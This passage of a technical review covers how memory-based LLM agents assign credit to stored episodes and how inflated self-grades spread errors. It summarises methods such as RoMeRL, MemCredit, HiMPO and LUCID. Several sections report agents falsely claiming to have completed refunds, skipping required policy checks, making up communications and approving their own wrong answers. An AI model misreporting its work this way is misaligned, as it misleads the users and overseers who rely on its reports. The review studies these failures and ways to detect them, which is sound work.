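More retrievals make the average more precise, but it remains an average over the same unrepresentative situations. For a plain average $\hat Q$ of $n$ independent rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, Yang and colleagues show that:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - v^1)^2\big] = a^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - \theta)^2\big] = (v^0 + a)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

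Only the last term of each shrinks as $n$ grows. If each complaint either succeeds or fails, $\sigma^2$ for the apology episode is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. The typical error in estimating $v^1$ is 0.24 after 10 retrievals, 0.205 after 100 and 0.2005 after 1,000, and never falls below 0.20. After 1,000 retrievals, the average has a standard error of only 0.014, so an engineer would be very confident in a misleading average.

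MemRL's running update is noisier than a plain average because it always gives the latest reward the same weight. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, the paper's bound implies that the apology episode's value could keep varying with a standard deviation of about 0.14, nearly three times the size of its true effect.

Subtracting the general success rate without the memory, 0.60, from the 0.75 observed with it removes part of the error but leaves a misleading gain of 0.15. To find the true effect, the shop would need to rerun the same complaints for which the agent had retrieved the memory, this time without it. The success rate would then be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80, so the memory's true effect is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05.

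Making an agent try neglected memories more often, to compensate for unreliable scores, can give undeserved credit to more of them. Yang and colleagues tested this on computer tasks with a store in which 10% of the entries were noise. When they added a bonus for rarely used memories to MemRL, a noisy entry's value went up an average of 7.2 times over ten rounds, compared with 3.7 without the bonus. The success rate fell from 79.2% to 78.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

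### Four slots for each task

RoMeRL, the system that Yang and colleagues propose, keeps at most four active episodes for each task:

| Slot | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Lasting success | The most efficient successful episode |
| Recovery | The first success after the agent's first failure |
| Useful failure | The failed episode with the highest stored utility, if that is above the starting value |
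| Latest failure | The most recent failed episode |

A new episode either replaces the contents of a slot or leaves the slots unchanged, so the number of values to learn doesn't grow. If a task receives 400 updates, 100 stored episodes would get an average of 4 each, while four slots would get an average of 100 each. The agent still retrieves memories by similarity and stored utility and updates every retrieved memory with MemRL's rule.

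In the main tests, agents made ten passes through tasks involving computer operations, databases, simulated households and everyday apps. RoMeRL scored 0.753 on average, against 0.724 for MemRL and 0.672 without memory. It stored about 7,000 entries to MemRL's 45,000 and needed 21% fewer calls to a language model. On the computer tasks, 9% of RoMeRL's active memories had not been updated since entering their slots, while 45% of MemRL's memories had never been updated. In the test with noisy entries, RoMeRL succeeded on 82.0% of tasks, and the average noisy entry's value went up 2.4 times.

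These are good results for a simple change, though the repeated passes suit a system that remembers the best solution to each task. A shop would first have to decide which complaints count as the same task. If it grouped lost parcels with late ones, the most efficient successful solution might be a quick refund that was right for only one of them.

RoMeRL limits how many bad memories can be active, but it doesn't estimate $\theta$. If the apology episode occupied a slot and the agent still retrieved it mainly for easy complaints, its value would still approach 0.75. Yang and colleagues bound the expected number of misleading slots using the rates at which clean slots become misleading and misleading ones recover. If those rates were 10% and 30% per step, about a quarter of the slots would be misleading in the long run. They acknowledge that measuring the rates would require paired runs with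 and without the memories.

The slots also complicate tracing, because a new episode inherits the value of the one it replaces. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, about a third of the gap between the inherited value and the new episode's own average would remain after five updates. An engineer who sees a value of 0.9 therefore needs to know when the episode entered the slot and how many updates it has had since.

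### Comparing the same decision with and without a memory

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, estimate a memory's contribution with removal tests that start from a saved situation and leave the other memories in place:

$$\Delta(m, S) = V(S \cup \{m\}) - V(S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of other memories in the prompt and $V$ is the expected result. A memory's value depends on the situation and on $S$, so the refund episode could be worth a lot on its own but nothing when the prompt also contains a near copy. Guo and colleagues vary the size of $S$ to capture some of this dependence, but they don't average the results into a Shapley value.

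The 1,041 comparisons came from 45 simulated household tasks and needed at most 2,082 replays. In 86.9% of the comparisons, the memory made no difference to the score. The average effect was 0.176 just after a failure and 0.029 at other times. How closely a memory matched the situation was almost unrelated to its effect, with a rank correlation of −0.011 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship).

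The 86.9% figure probably understates how often memories mattered. The score was +1 if the agent completed the task at that step, −1 if it chose an impossible action or repeated a failed one, and 0 otherwise. If a memory led the agent to open the right cupboard rather than a wrong one ten steps before the end, the score would be 0 either way. The main statistics also come from removing one memory from the full set of candidates, which hides the effect of duplicates.

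Replaying every decision for every memory would be too slow in normal use, so Guo and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict the effect from features such as a memory's age, type and overlap with the others. The agent first picks out candidates that seem relevant to the situation, then adds the memory with the highest predicted benefit per token until none seems worth including or the space runs out. This needs no further replays. The table compares the results with those of keyword search and of MemArbiter, which selects memories by hand-written rules:

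| Selection method | Household tasks, 500 tokens of memory | Household tasks, 750 tokens | Online shopping score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 65.7% | 81.3% | 0.407 |
| MemArbiter | 82.8% | 85.8% | 0.586 |
| MemCredit | 86.6% | 90.3% | 0.612 |

In the shopping test, MemCredit used 152 tokens of memory per decision and MemArbiter used 428. MemCredit's improvement over keyword search is large, but it completed only 5 more of the 134 tasks than MemArbiter with 500 tokens. That lead is about 3.7 percentage points, and the paper reports that repeated runs of the same system can differ by up to 3 points. Another version of the estimator completed only two more tasks than MemArbiter.

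The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the measured effects on tasks left out of training. They may be good enough to improve an agent's choices on average, but they shouldn't be used to explain a particular action. An engineer who wants to explain one refund still needs to replay that decision.

### Testing each candidate before answering

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, runs the comparison at the moment of retrieval. For each candidate memory, the model answers the request without any memory, with the memory, and with an altered version of it. Software scores the three answers against the correct one:

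$$\text{Utility} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{Stability} = s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{altered}}$$

The agent keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. The agent can reuse one no-memory answer for all the candidates, so ten candidates require 21 answers before it writes the final one.

The paper's stability rule is meant to reject memories whose benefit disappears when the wording changes, but it rejects only memories that do better after the change. A memory that scores 1 as written and 0 when altered has a stability of 1 and passes easily. If the alteration changes the facts, a large drop in score could be a good sign, because it would show that the answer depends on the memory's content.

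On 87 questions about long conversations, the method achieved a success rate of 81.6% and rejected 99% of the harmful memories that Srivastava had added. But the software had access to the correct answers and to labels that marked memories as harmful, so the 99% rejection rate is little evidence that the comparison can detect harmful memories by itself. A working agent would have to predict those labels and score its answers some other way.

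Testing candidates separately can also miss memories that are useful only together. If one memory contains a customer's order number and another records which order was late, neither may improve the answer alone, so the agent would discard both.

### Giving credit for a rewrite

Some agents keep a single block of notes and rewrite it as they work. Final success is a poor measure of whether the latest rewrite improved the notes, because a search tool might have returned wrong information that the agent then recorded accurately.

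To separate these cases, *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with the old notes and with the new ones. Both prompts include everything else the model had before the rewrite, including the latest tool result. If the new notes merely copy a misleading result, they add little to what the model can already see, so the rewrite scores near zero and isn't blamed for the failure. If the rewrite drops a key fact, the correct answer becomes less likely and the score is negative.

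A third measurement is how likely the rewrite is when the model is given the correct answer, and the method gives more weight to the score when the two signals agree. All three measurements use existing text, so the model generates nothing extra. Yan and colleagues use the scores to train the model that writes the notes. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, this model gave exactly the right answer 2.2 percentage points more often than one trained with MemPO, an earlier method that relies more on the final outcome.

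Keeping the latest result in view has a drawback, because a rewrite that saves a correct and important fact may also get almost no credit while the original is still there. (HiMPO can pass some credit back from later rewrites to make up for this.) Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, deal with it more directly by testing each rewrite on later tasks as well. They give the same reader, a model whose weights stay fixed, the notes from before and after the rewrite:

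$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N}\big(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\big)$$

$F_{t,j}$ is the reader's score on task $j$ with the notes from rewrite $t$. Subtracting $F_{t-1,j}$ removes inherited utility, the value of information that was already in the notes.

In the earlier example, the shop's agent replaced a customer's office address with news of her promotion. If the new entry helps with a question about her job in June but fails on a question about a delivery in July and another in August, its gain is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A test covering only June would have given it +1.

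Tang and colleagues used these gains to train a model that takes notes on scientific papers, reading them one section at a time. The reader's task was to extract the methods, datasets and results that belonged together. Scores are out of 100, and the last three rows use the same reader:

| Notes | Items found | Relations found | Average length of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 18.0 | – |
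| Before training | 37.8 | 15.5 | 202 tokens |
| MemAgent, trained on final results | 50.9 | 24.9 | 64 tokens |
| Trained on each rewrite's gain | 51.3 | 26.5 | 43 tokens |

The untrained notes were worse than no notes, but training on the gains made them much shorter and more useful. The lead over MemAgent was 0.4 points for items, within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.9), and 1.6 points for relations, slightly more than that variation (1.3). The comparison between the reward schemes tested is more informative, since only the full scheme, which subtracts inherited utility and counts later tasks, consistently beat having no notes on both measures.

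The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of sections, because each version of the notes is tested on every later task. Skipping sections with nothing to extract kept this to 8.3 reader calls per training document, and the whole training run took about 27 GPU-hours. The agent needs no comparisons after training. The gains don't show how to divide credit between rewrites that depend on each other. If one rewrite records the order number and the next records which order was late, the second gets credit for all the improvement that first appears after it.

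### Withholding a memory at random

Even without correct answers or a simulator, a shop could estimate a memory's contribution by randomly withholding it some of the times the agent would have retrieved it, then comparing the results with and without it. Randomization would make the two groups of complaints similar on average, so the apology episode would get no credit for appearing mostly in easy complaints.

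This needs no extra runs, but it does need many complaints. If the success rate were 0.75 with the episode and 0.80 without it, the shop would need about 560 complaints in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. That is feasible for a few memories that the agent retrieves every day. For an episode that comes up twice a month, collecting enough complaints would take more than 40 years.

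## How wrong rewards enter memory and spread

A misspecified reward is wrong from the start, whereas the memory-reward trap can arise from accurate ratings. Language-model agents tend to repeat what they retrieve, so one episode with an undeserved high score can lead to many more like it.

### Where wrong scores come from

In most experiments, agents learn from fairly reliable scores, because the researchers have the correct answer or a program that checks the result. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that some systems, such as ReasoningBank, instead have a language model assess each run. Deployed agents often have no better source of scores, and the model may be grading its own work.

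Self-grades are risky because agents often claim success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by eight model families on simulated customer-service tasks. In 36% of them, the agent's last message falsely claimed that it had completed an action, such as a refund. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking that it had. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the rate was 3%. Independent checks may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks could differ in other ways.

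Asking another model to judge the run didn't solve the problem. Advani tried five judges with five prompts each, and the best combination distinguished false claims from real successes with an AUROC of only 0.64. The judges also rated runs lower when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. If the shop used such a judge, its agent would score higher for falsely reporting a refund than for admitting that the payment had failed.

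A customer's rating comes from outside the agent, but it may measure the wrong goal, as in the parcel example. Such errors can be dangerous. In one test by Shao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a medical agent with a memory of past feedback, and it offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated this kind of test with 11 models and also found much more unsafe behaviour when the agents had memory.

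Automatic tests can miss part of a task, especially if they check only the final result. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that 27% to 78% of reported successes on a customer-service benchmark broke required procedures. These figures are uncertain because a language model made some of the judgements. Some agents skipped policy checks or made up communications. If the shop's agent refunds the right amount without checking whether the customer is eligible, it may pass the test and store the shortcut in memory as a success.

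Luck can have a similar effect, as *Lessons from Luck* (2026) points out in its review of self-written memories. An agent that guesses an order number correctly will pass the test, and its memory may then lead it to guess again.

### How closely agents follow past episodes

Wrong scores do more harm because agents tend not to question past episodes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a pattern they call experience-following, in which an agent given a request that closely resembles a stored one often produces output that closely resembles the stored output.

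In the 2025 version of the study, Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. For the hospital agent, the researchers compared requests by meaning and used a tool for detecting copied code to compare programs. As the agents' memory stores grew, the past requests they retrieved were more similar to the current one, and their outputs became more similar to the retrieved outputs.

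That pattern alone doesn't prove copying, because similar requests often have similar correct answers. Also, the charts show running averages, which can rise together even when the values for individual tasks aren't closely related.

A further experiment with the driving agent gives stronger evidence that errors in stored examples affect its decisions. The researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones, and performance improved immediately. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time when the agent stored every episode or let a language model choose which to keep. This is error propagation, in which a bad example leads to a bad decision that the agent stores as another example.

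The researchers also measured how well each agent performed with different rules for adding episodes:

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every episode | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

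Storing every episode made two agents perform worse than adding none, and made almost no difference for the third. Storing only the episodes a language model approved helped the hospital agent a lot, but the driving agent would still have done better without adding any.

The hospital agent's result is surprising because its approval signal was so poor. The signal was the agent's own indication that it had finished. The agent added 1,781 new episodes this way but answered only about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the added episodes must have been wrong. Its accuracy was still nearly double what it was with a fixed store, which shows that a memory with many errors can be better than a small one without them.

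With the strict check, the driving agent eventually did slightly better using its own stored paths than using the correct ones, which suggests that the most accurate episode is not always the most useful example.

### Errors that outlast the original memory

Errors can also return after an engineer has deleted the memory that caused them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose the shop's agent reads a few well-rated refunds and writes a rule to offer refunds to all upset customers. It follows the rule and stores the new refunds in memory. If an engineer then deletes the rule, the agent can read those refunds and write the rule again.

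Wang and colleagues propose storing only records of past tasks and their outcomes, then writing fresh guidance for each new task. In their tests, this method had a higher overall success rate on new tasks than the other memory designs. The method stops a faulty rule from persisting as a separate entry, but it can't correct a wrong score in the records.

*MemDoctor* (2026) traced errors through the memory of an agent that handles both images and text. Planting distorted values in its memory raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a control edit, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. Distracting records in the search results had no measurable effect in 320 tests. The planted errors were false facts rather than inflated scores, but the results show how readily a model can repeat a specific, plausible mistake.

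### How often models approve their own wrong answers

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often self-grades inflate the value of wrong episodes. Models answered factual questions and graded their answers without seeing the correct ones. Leniency is the share of wrong answers that the agent grades as correct:

$$\ell = \Pr(r = 1 \mid U = 0)$$

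Here $r$ is the self-grade and $U$ is the true result, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The results were:

| Model | Leniency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 26–35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 49–58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 36–47% |

These figures show that the problem affects models from two companies, including one large model. They cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not determine the correct answers in the same way for every model.

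Leniency also differs from the share of approved answers that are wrong, which depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. The researchers tested repairs on a set of 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model approved 144 of them, but only 15 of those were correct, so about 90% of the approved answers were wrong. Its leniency on that set was at least 45%, because it approved 129 of at most 285 wrong answers. The same model's leniency may vary a lot from one set of questions to another.

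### Two routes from a high score to more errors

An inflated score can increase a wrong memory's influence by making the agent more likely to retrieve it. Asadolahi and colleagues model a store with $W$ wrong memories and $R$ correct ones. Correct memories have a score of 1. An honest grader gives wrong memories 0, and a lenient one gives them $b$, which is above 0 and at most 1. If the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, inflation multiplies the wrong memories' share of retrievals by:

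$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,\big(W + R\,e^{1/T}\big)}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}}$$

A smaller $T$ makes retrieval favour high scores more strongly. Suppose the shop has 20 wrong episodes and 80 correct ones, with $T$ = 0.5. With accurate scores, about 3.3% of retrievals go to wrong episodes. If the grader gives every wrong episode a 1, the share rises to 20%, so $A_{\text{ret}}$ is 6.1.

In this extreme case, wrong episodes make up the same share of retrievals as they do of the store, just as they would if the agent ignored scores. In the model, inflation can remove the benefit of scoring, but it can't make retrieval worse than it would be without scores. Real graders can do more damage because they also give low scores to some correct episodes.

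Asadolahi and colleagues found that, among wrong memories, the most overrated also tended to be the most reused. This is almost inevitable when an agent ranks memories by score, because a wrong memory is overrated by the full amount of its score.

A high score can also make the agent trust a memory more once it has retrieved it. If $\tau(Q)$ is the weight the agent gives to a memory with score $Q$, the increase in influence is:

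$$A_{\text{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}$$

For example, the shop's agent might follow a refund episode 60% of the time when it is labeled a success but only 20% when it is labeled a failure. Inflation would then triple the episode's influence, even if the agent retrieved it just as often. If both routes applied, their effects would multiply, for a total increase of about 18-fold.

Shao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that agents' trust in retrieved memories contributes to unsafe actions. They told agents to treat these memories as references and decide independently, which lowered the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. They did not test whether agents put more trust in memories with higher scores.

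Both formulas compare a store with correct rewards to one with inflated rewards at a single moment. To find out whether errors build up over time, Asadolahi and colleagues needed a model in which the agent's decisions affect what it stores.

### A model of the feedback loop

The model follows $p$, the share of trusted memories that are wrong. A trusted memory is one that the agent has graded as correct. Each round has three steps:

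1. The agent retrieves trusted memories and makes errors at a rate of $e = e_0 + \kappa p$, up to a maximum of 1. The base error $e_0$ is the rate when every trusted memory is correct, and the coupling $\kappa$ measures how steeply errors increase as more trusted memories are wrong.
2. The agent grades its answers. It approves a wrong one with probability $\ell$ (leniency) and a correct one with probability $s$ (sensitivity).
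3. The approved answers determine the new share of trusted memories that are wrong:

$$q(p) = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}$$

The researchers estimated the four values from an agent that turned questions into database queries. It worked through the 1,534 questions in the development set of BIRD, a public benchmark. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past episodes and saw the grade it had given each one. Grades did not affect retrieval, so inflated grades could have an effect only through trust.

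The base error was 0.32, coupling 0.38, leniency 0.76 and sensitivity 0.90. If every trusted memory starts out correct, the agent approves wrong answers at a rate of 0.32 × 0.76 = 0.243 and correct ones at a rate of 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.612. The wrong share of the approved answers is 0.243 / 0.855, or 28%. Without feedback, it would stay there. With feedback, those wrong memories cause more errors in the next round:

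| Wrong share of trusted memories | Error rate | Wrong share after the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| 28.4% | 42.8% | 38.7% |
| 38.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| 42.5% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| 44.8% | 49.0% | 44.8% |

The last row is the point at which the store stops changing. To find it directly, one sets $q(p) = p$ and rearranges:

$$\kappa(\ell-s)\,p^2 + \big(e_0(\ell-s) + s - \kappa\ell\big)\,p - e_0\ell = 0$$

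With the measured values, this becomes −0.0532$p^2$ + 0.5664$p$ − 0.2432 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is $p$ = 0.448. The model therefore predicts that about 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, compared with the 42% the researchers observed.

The predicted level is stable because a small disturbance shrinks to about 38% of its size with each round. With the other values unchanged, errors would fill the whole store only if the coupling reached 0.68. At that coupling, an agent whose trusted memories were all wrong would fail every time, so no new correct memories could enter.

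### Other explanations for the match

All of these estimates come from a single preprint and rely on a simplified model. The model treats the trusted memories as one well-mixed pool, although the agent retrieves the ones most similar to each question. It keeps leniency and sensitivity constant, although some answers are harder to grade than others. It also assumes that the error rate rises linearly with the share of retrieved memories that are wrong. The measured error rate rose from 32% when none of the retrieved trusted memories were wrong to 61% when all of them were, but the model's line would reach 70%. A coupling of 0.29, which fits those two endpoints, would predict that 39% of trusted memories are wrong.

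The coupling may come entirely from the difficulty of the questions rather than the memories' influence. If the agent fails on several questions about a confusing database, it will probably fail on the next one whether or not it reads the earlier attempts. Asadolahi and colleagues checked for this by separating simple, moderate and challenging questions, and the coupling remained between 0.32 and 0.40. But questions within each group can still vary in difficulty.

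Another of their checks strengthens this concern. They recalculated the coupling from the eight nearest memories and got 0.44, although the agent had read only four of them. The other four could not have influenced its answers, but they may have helped predict its errors because they came from similarly difficult questions.

The 28% figure is also a doubtful baseline for an agent without feedback. It assumes the 32% error rate from questions where the agent retrieved no wrong trusted memories, and these may have been easier than average. An otherwise identical agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With that error rate and the same leniency and sensitivity, 43% of the approved answers would be wrong, which is closer to the observed 42% than the feedback model's prediction is. A lenient grader and difficult questions could therefore have produced the same 42% without any feedback,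 though it's also possible that correct memories helped the agent about as much as wrong ones harmed it, as the feedback model would suggest.

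## Detecting and lowering inflated rewards

To repair a store with inflated scores, an engineer first has to identify them. The engineer can't do this from the agent's self-grades, because a wrong episode that the agent approved has the same score as a right one.

### Why rescaling does not work

Suppose the shop's store contains two refund episodes, each with a self-grade of 1. One refund was due and the other was not. An engineer who knows that the agent is a lenient grader might multiply every score by 0.6, but both episodes would then have a score of 0.6. Any rule $g$ that uses only the score has the same problem:

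$$Q_i = Q_j \;\Rightarrow\; g(Q_i) = g(Q_j)$$

If the rule also keeps the scores in the same order, an agent that ranks memories by score will retrieve the same ones as before. If an agent adds similarity and score, shrinking the scores would give similarity more influence, but the agent would still treat the two refunds alike.

Asadolahi and colleagues tried several such rules on 50 factual answers. Subtracting the mean, changing the spread and similar adjustments all left the AUROC at 0.41, so a right answer was slightly less likely than a wrong one to have the higher score. Two rules fitted using the correct answers reached 0.59 and 0.60. The first probably just reversed the ranking, since 0.59 is 1 − 0.41. These figures are rough because the store had only four correct answers, judging by the fact that even a perfect ranking put only four in its top ten. The argument about equal scores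 doesn't depend on these figures.

### What makes a checker useful

Separating the two refunds takes new evidence about each one. A checker is anything that supplies a second score, $V$, such as another model, a search or a program. With $r$ for the self-grade and $U$ for the truth, the two errors are:

$$b_i = r_i - U_i, \qquad \nu_i = V_i - U_i$$

Asadolahi and colleagues look for a checker whose score correlates strongly with the truth and whose error $\nu$ correlates little with the self-grade's error $b$. They call the second property the error-independence assumption.

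For example, the agent may have approved a refund that wasn't due because its closing message sounded reassuring. A second model that reads the same message may make the same mistake. A program that looks up the parcel in the courier's records can also be wrong, but not because the message sounded reassuring.

The researchers compared checkers on the earlier set of 300 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, where only 15 of the 144 approved answers were correct. Each checker could lower scores but not raise them. The stored scores began with a correlation of 0.22 with the truth:

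| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation of its errors with the original bias | Store's correlation with truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
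| Comparison with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Checking answers against retrieved evidence worked far better than the alternatives. It lowered the scores of 123 wrong answers and none of the 15 right ones, so the share of approved answers that were right rose from 10% to 71%. Lowering 123 scores at random would have included about 13 of the right answers and reduced the correlation between stored scores and correctness by 0.16. Even using the correct answers to decide which scores to lower gave a correlation of 0.97 rather than 1, presumably because the model had rejected a right answer and the rule could not raise its score.

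Checking answers against retrieved evidence worked convincingly better than the other methods, although the exact correlations are uncertain because the store has so few correct answers. This advantage is expected on factual questions, where searching for evidence comes close to looking up the answer.

The agent's and the checker's errors can be correlated even when the two grade independently, because each error is a grade minus the same true value. If half the answers in a store were correct and the agent and the checker each graded by tossing a separate fair coin, their errors would have a correlation of 0.5. This correlation depends on the share of correct answers, so a cut-off for the measure of independence that works for one store may be wrong for another.

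### Why a panel of judges adds little

Averaging several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Here, the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, so averaging left much of the bias in place. Even the best possible combination of the three, which the researchers fitted using the correct answers, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is:

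$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main set of 1,000 items it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using only one judge from each company didn't help, since the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some "errors" were minority opinions. But even on a separate task with definite answers, the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes.

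### How much inflation a checker can remove

Asadolahi and colleagues go further and claim that independence is necessary for correcting inflation. They consider a correction that moves each score part of the way towards the checker's:

$$Q'_i = Q_i - \alpha\,(Q_i - V_i)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. They then split the checker's error into a part that follows the self-grade's error and a remainder $\eta$ that has no correlation with it:

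$$\nu = \beta b + \eta$$

A slope $\beta$ of 0 means that the checker doesn't repeat the self-grade's errors, and a slope of 1 means that on average it repeats them in full. After the correction, the variance of the inflation is:

$$\text{Var}(b') = \big(1-\alpha(1-\beta)\big)^2\,\text{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\text{Var}(\eta)$$

At the best step size, the amount removed is:

$$\text{Var}(b) - \text{Var}(b') = \frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b)+\text{Var}(\eta)}$$

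(The variance ignores any inflation that is the same for every episode, but subtracting a constant would correct that.) If $\text{Var}(\eta)$ is half of $\text{Var}(b)$, the results are:

| Slope $\beta$ | Best step | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The formula allows some improvement, possibly tiny, whenever $\beta$ is below 1, and none when $\beta$ is 1 or above. It therefore doesn't support the claim that independence is necessary. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 likewise improved the store slightly even though its errors had a correlation of 0.31 with the original bias.

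But a dependent checker is easy to misuse. If the slope is 0.9, replacing every score with the checker's would raise the variance by 31%. To choose a safe step, an engineer needs the correct answers for at least a sample of episodes.

Independence may also explain less of retrieved evidence's success than the paper suggests. If a checker's errors vary as much as the self-grade's and have a correlation of $c$ with them, the removable share simplifies to $(1-c)/2$, which is about 48% for a correlation of 0.05 and 35% for 0.31. The observed difference between retrieved evidence and GPT-5.4 was much greater, so most of it probably came from retrieved evidence making fewer errors of any kind.

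### LUCID's checks on database queries

Some wrong database queries are recognisable without the correct answer. Asadolahi and colleagues use this in LUCID, a method that checks each query an agent has stored in three ways:

1. **Does it run properly?** LUCID runs the query twice and flags it if it causes an error, takes more than 30 seconds or gives different results.
2. **Does it return anything?** LUCID flags a query that returns nothing, or only blank values, when the question expects an answer.
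3. **Do its search terms come from the question?** LUCID flags a query that filters by a name or similar text that the question doesn't contain, because the agent may have copied it from an unrelated episode.

LUCID changes a flagged episode's grade from 1 to 0. It doesn't delete the episode or rewrite the query, so the agent can still retrieve the episode but now sees it labelled as a failure. The checks need no extra calls to a language model.

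Suppose a manager asks the shop's agent how many parcels to Leeds arrived late. A query that filters for Bristol would fail the third check. But a query that counts every parcel to Leeds, late or not, would pass all three. A correct query might fail, for instance if the database stores Leeds as "LDS".

### When lowering a score is worth the risk

Lowering the score of a good episode does harm, so the checks have to be right often enough. Let $\rho$ be their precision, the share of flagged episodes that are really wrong. If lowering a wrong episode's score gains $g$ on average and lowering a good one's loses $h$, the expected benefit per flag is:

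$$\rho g - (1-\rho)h$$

This is above zero when $\rho g + \rho h > h$, or:

$$\rho > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

Suppose lowering the score of a wrong refund episode saves the shop £30 in later refunds, while lowering the score of a good one costs £10 in badly handled complaints. The precision threshold is then 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. At a precision of 0.90, 100 flags would save a net 90 × £30 − 10 × £10 = £2,600. If good episodes were rare and losing one cost £300, the threshold would rise to 0.91 and the same 100 flags would lose a net £300.

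The formula doesn't include the share of wrong episodes that the checks miss, so a checker that finds few wrong episodes can still be useful if it is usually right about the ones it flags.

LUCID's precision was 0.90 across 649 flags, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.875 to 0.920. The researchers compare this with a threshold of 0.5, which assumes that the gain from rightly lowering a score equals the loss from wrongly lowering one. They didn't measure either, but the checks would pass unless the loss was at least nine times the gain.

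The precision of 0.90 may overstate how often LUCID is right when it lowers a grade. The paper compares it with the share of all episodes that were wrong, about 46%, rather than the 42% among those the agent had approved. This suggests that the 649 flags include episodes the agent had already graded as failures, where LUCID changes nothing. Queries that crash, for example, are easy for both LUCID and the agent to reject.

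### Results on 1,534 database questions

The researchers ran the agent on the full set of BIRD questions in two different random orders, with everything except the stored grades the same for both memory agents. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right result:

| Agent | First order | Second order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
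| LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory helped a little despite its many errors, and LUCID added another 2.9 points, or about 45 questions. LUCID's gain was 1.9 points in the first order (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the second (2.1 to 5.6). Because the gain roughly doubled between orders, two orders are too few to estimate its size reliably.

The two memory agents differed only in their stored grades, so the experiment is good evidence that LUCID's changes caused the improvement. It doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on picking the right episodes, because the researchers tested random demotion only on the factual answers. They also didn't test running the same checks on each new query before the agent submitted it. A team that already had these checks might gain more by having the agent correct a faulty query before submitting it.

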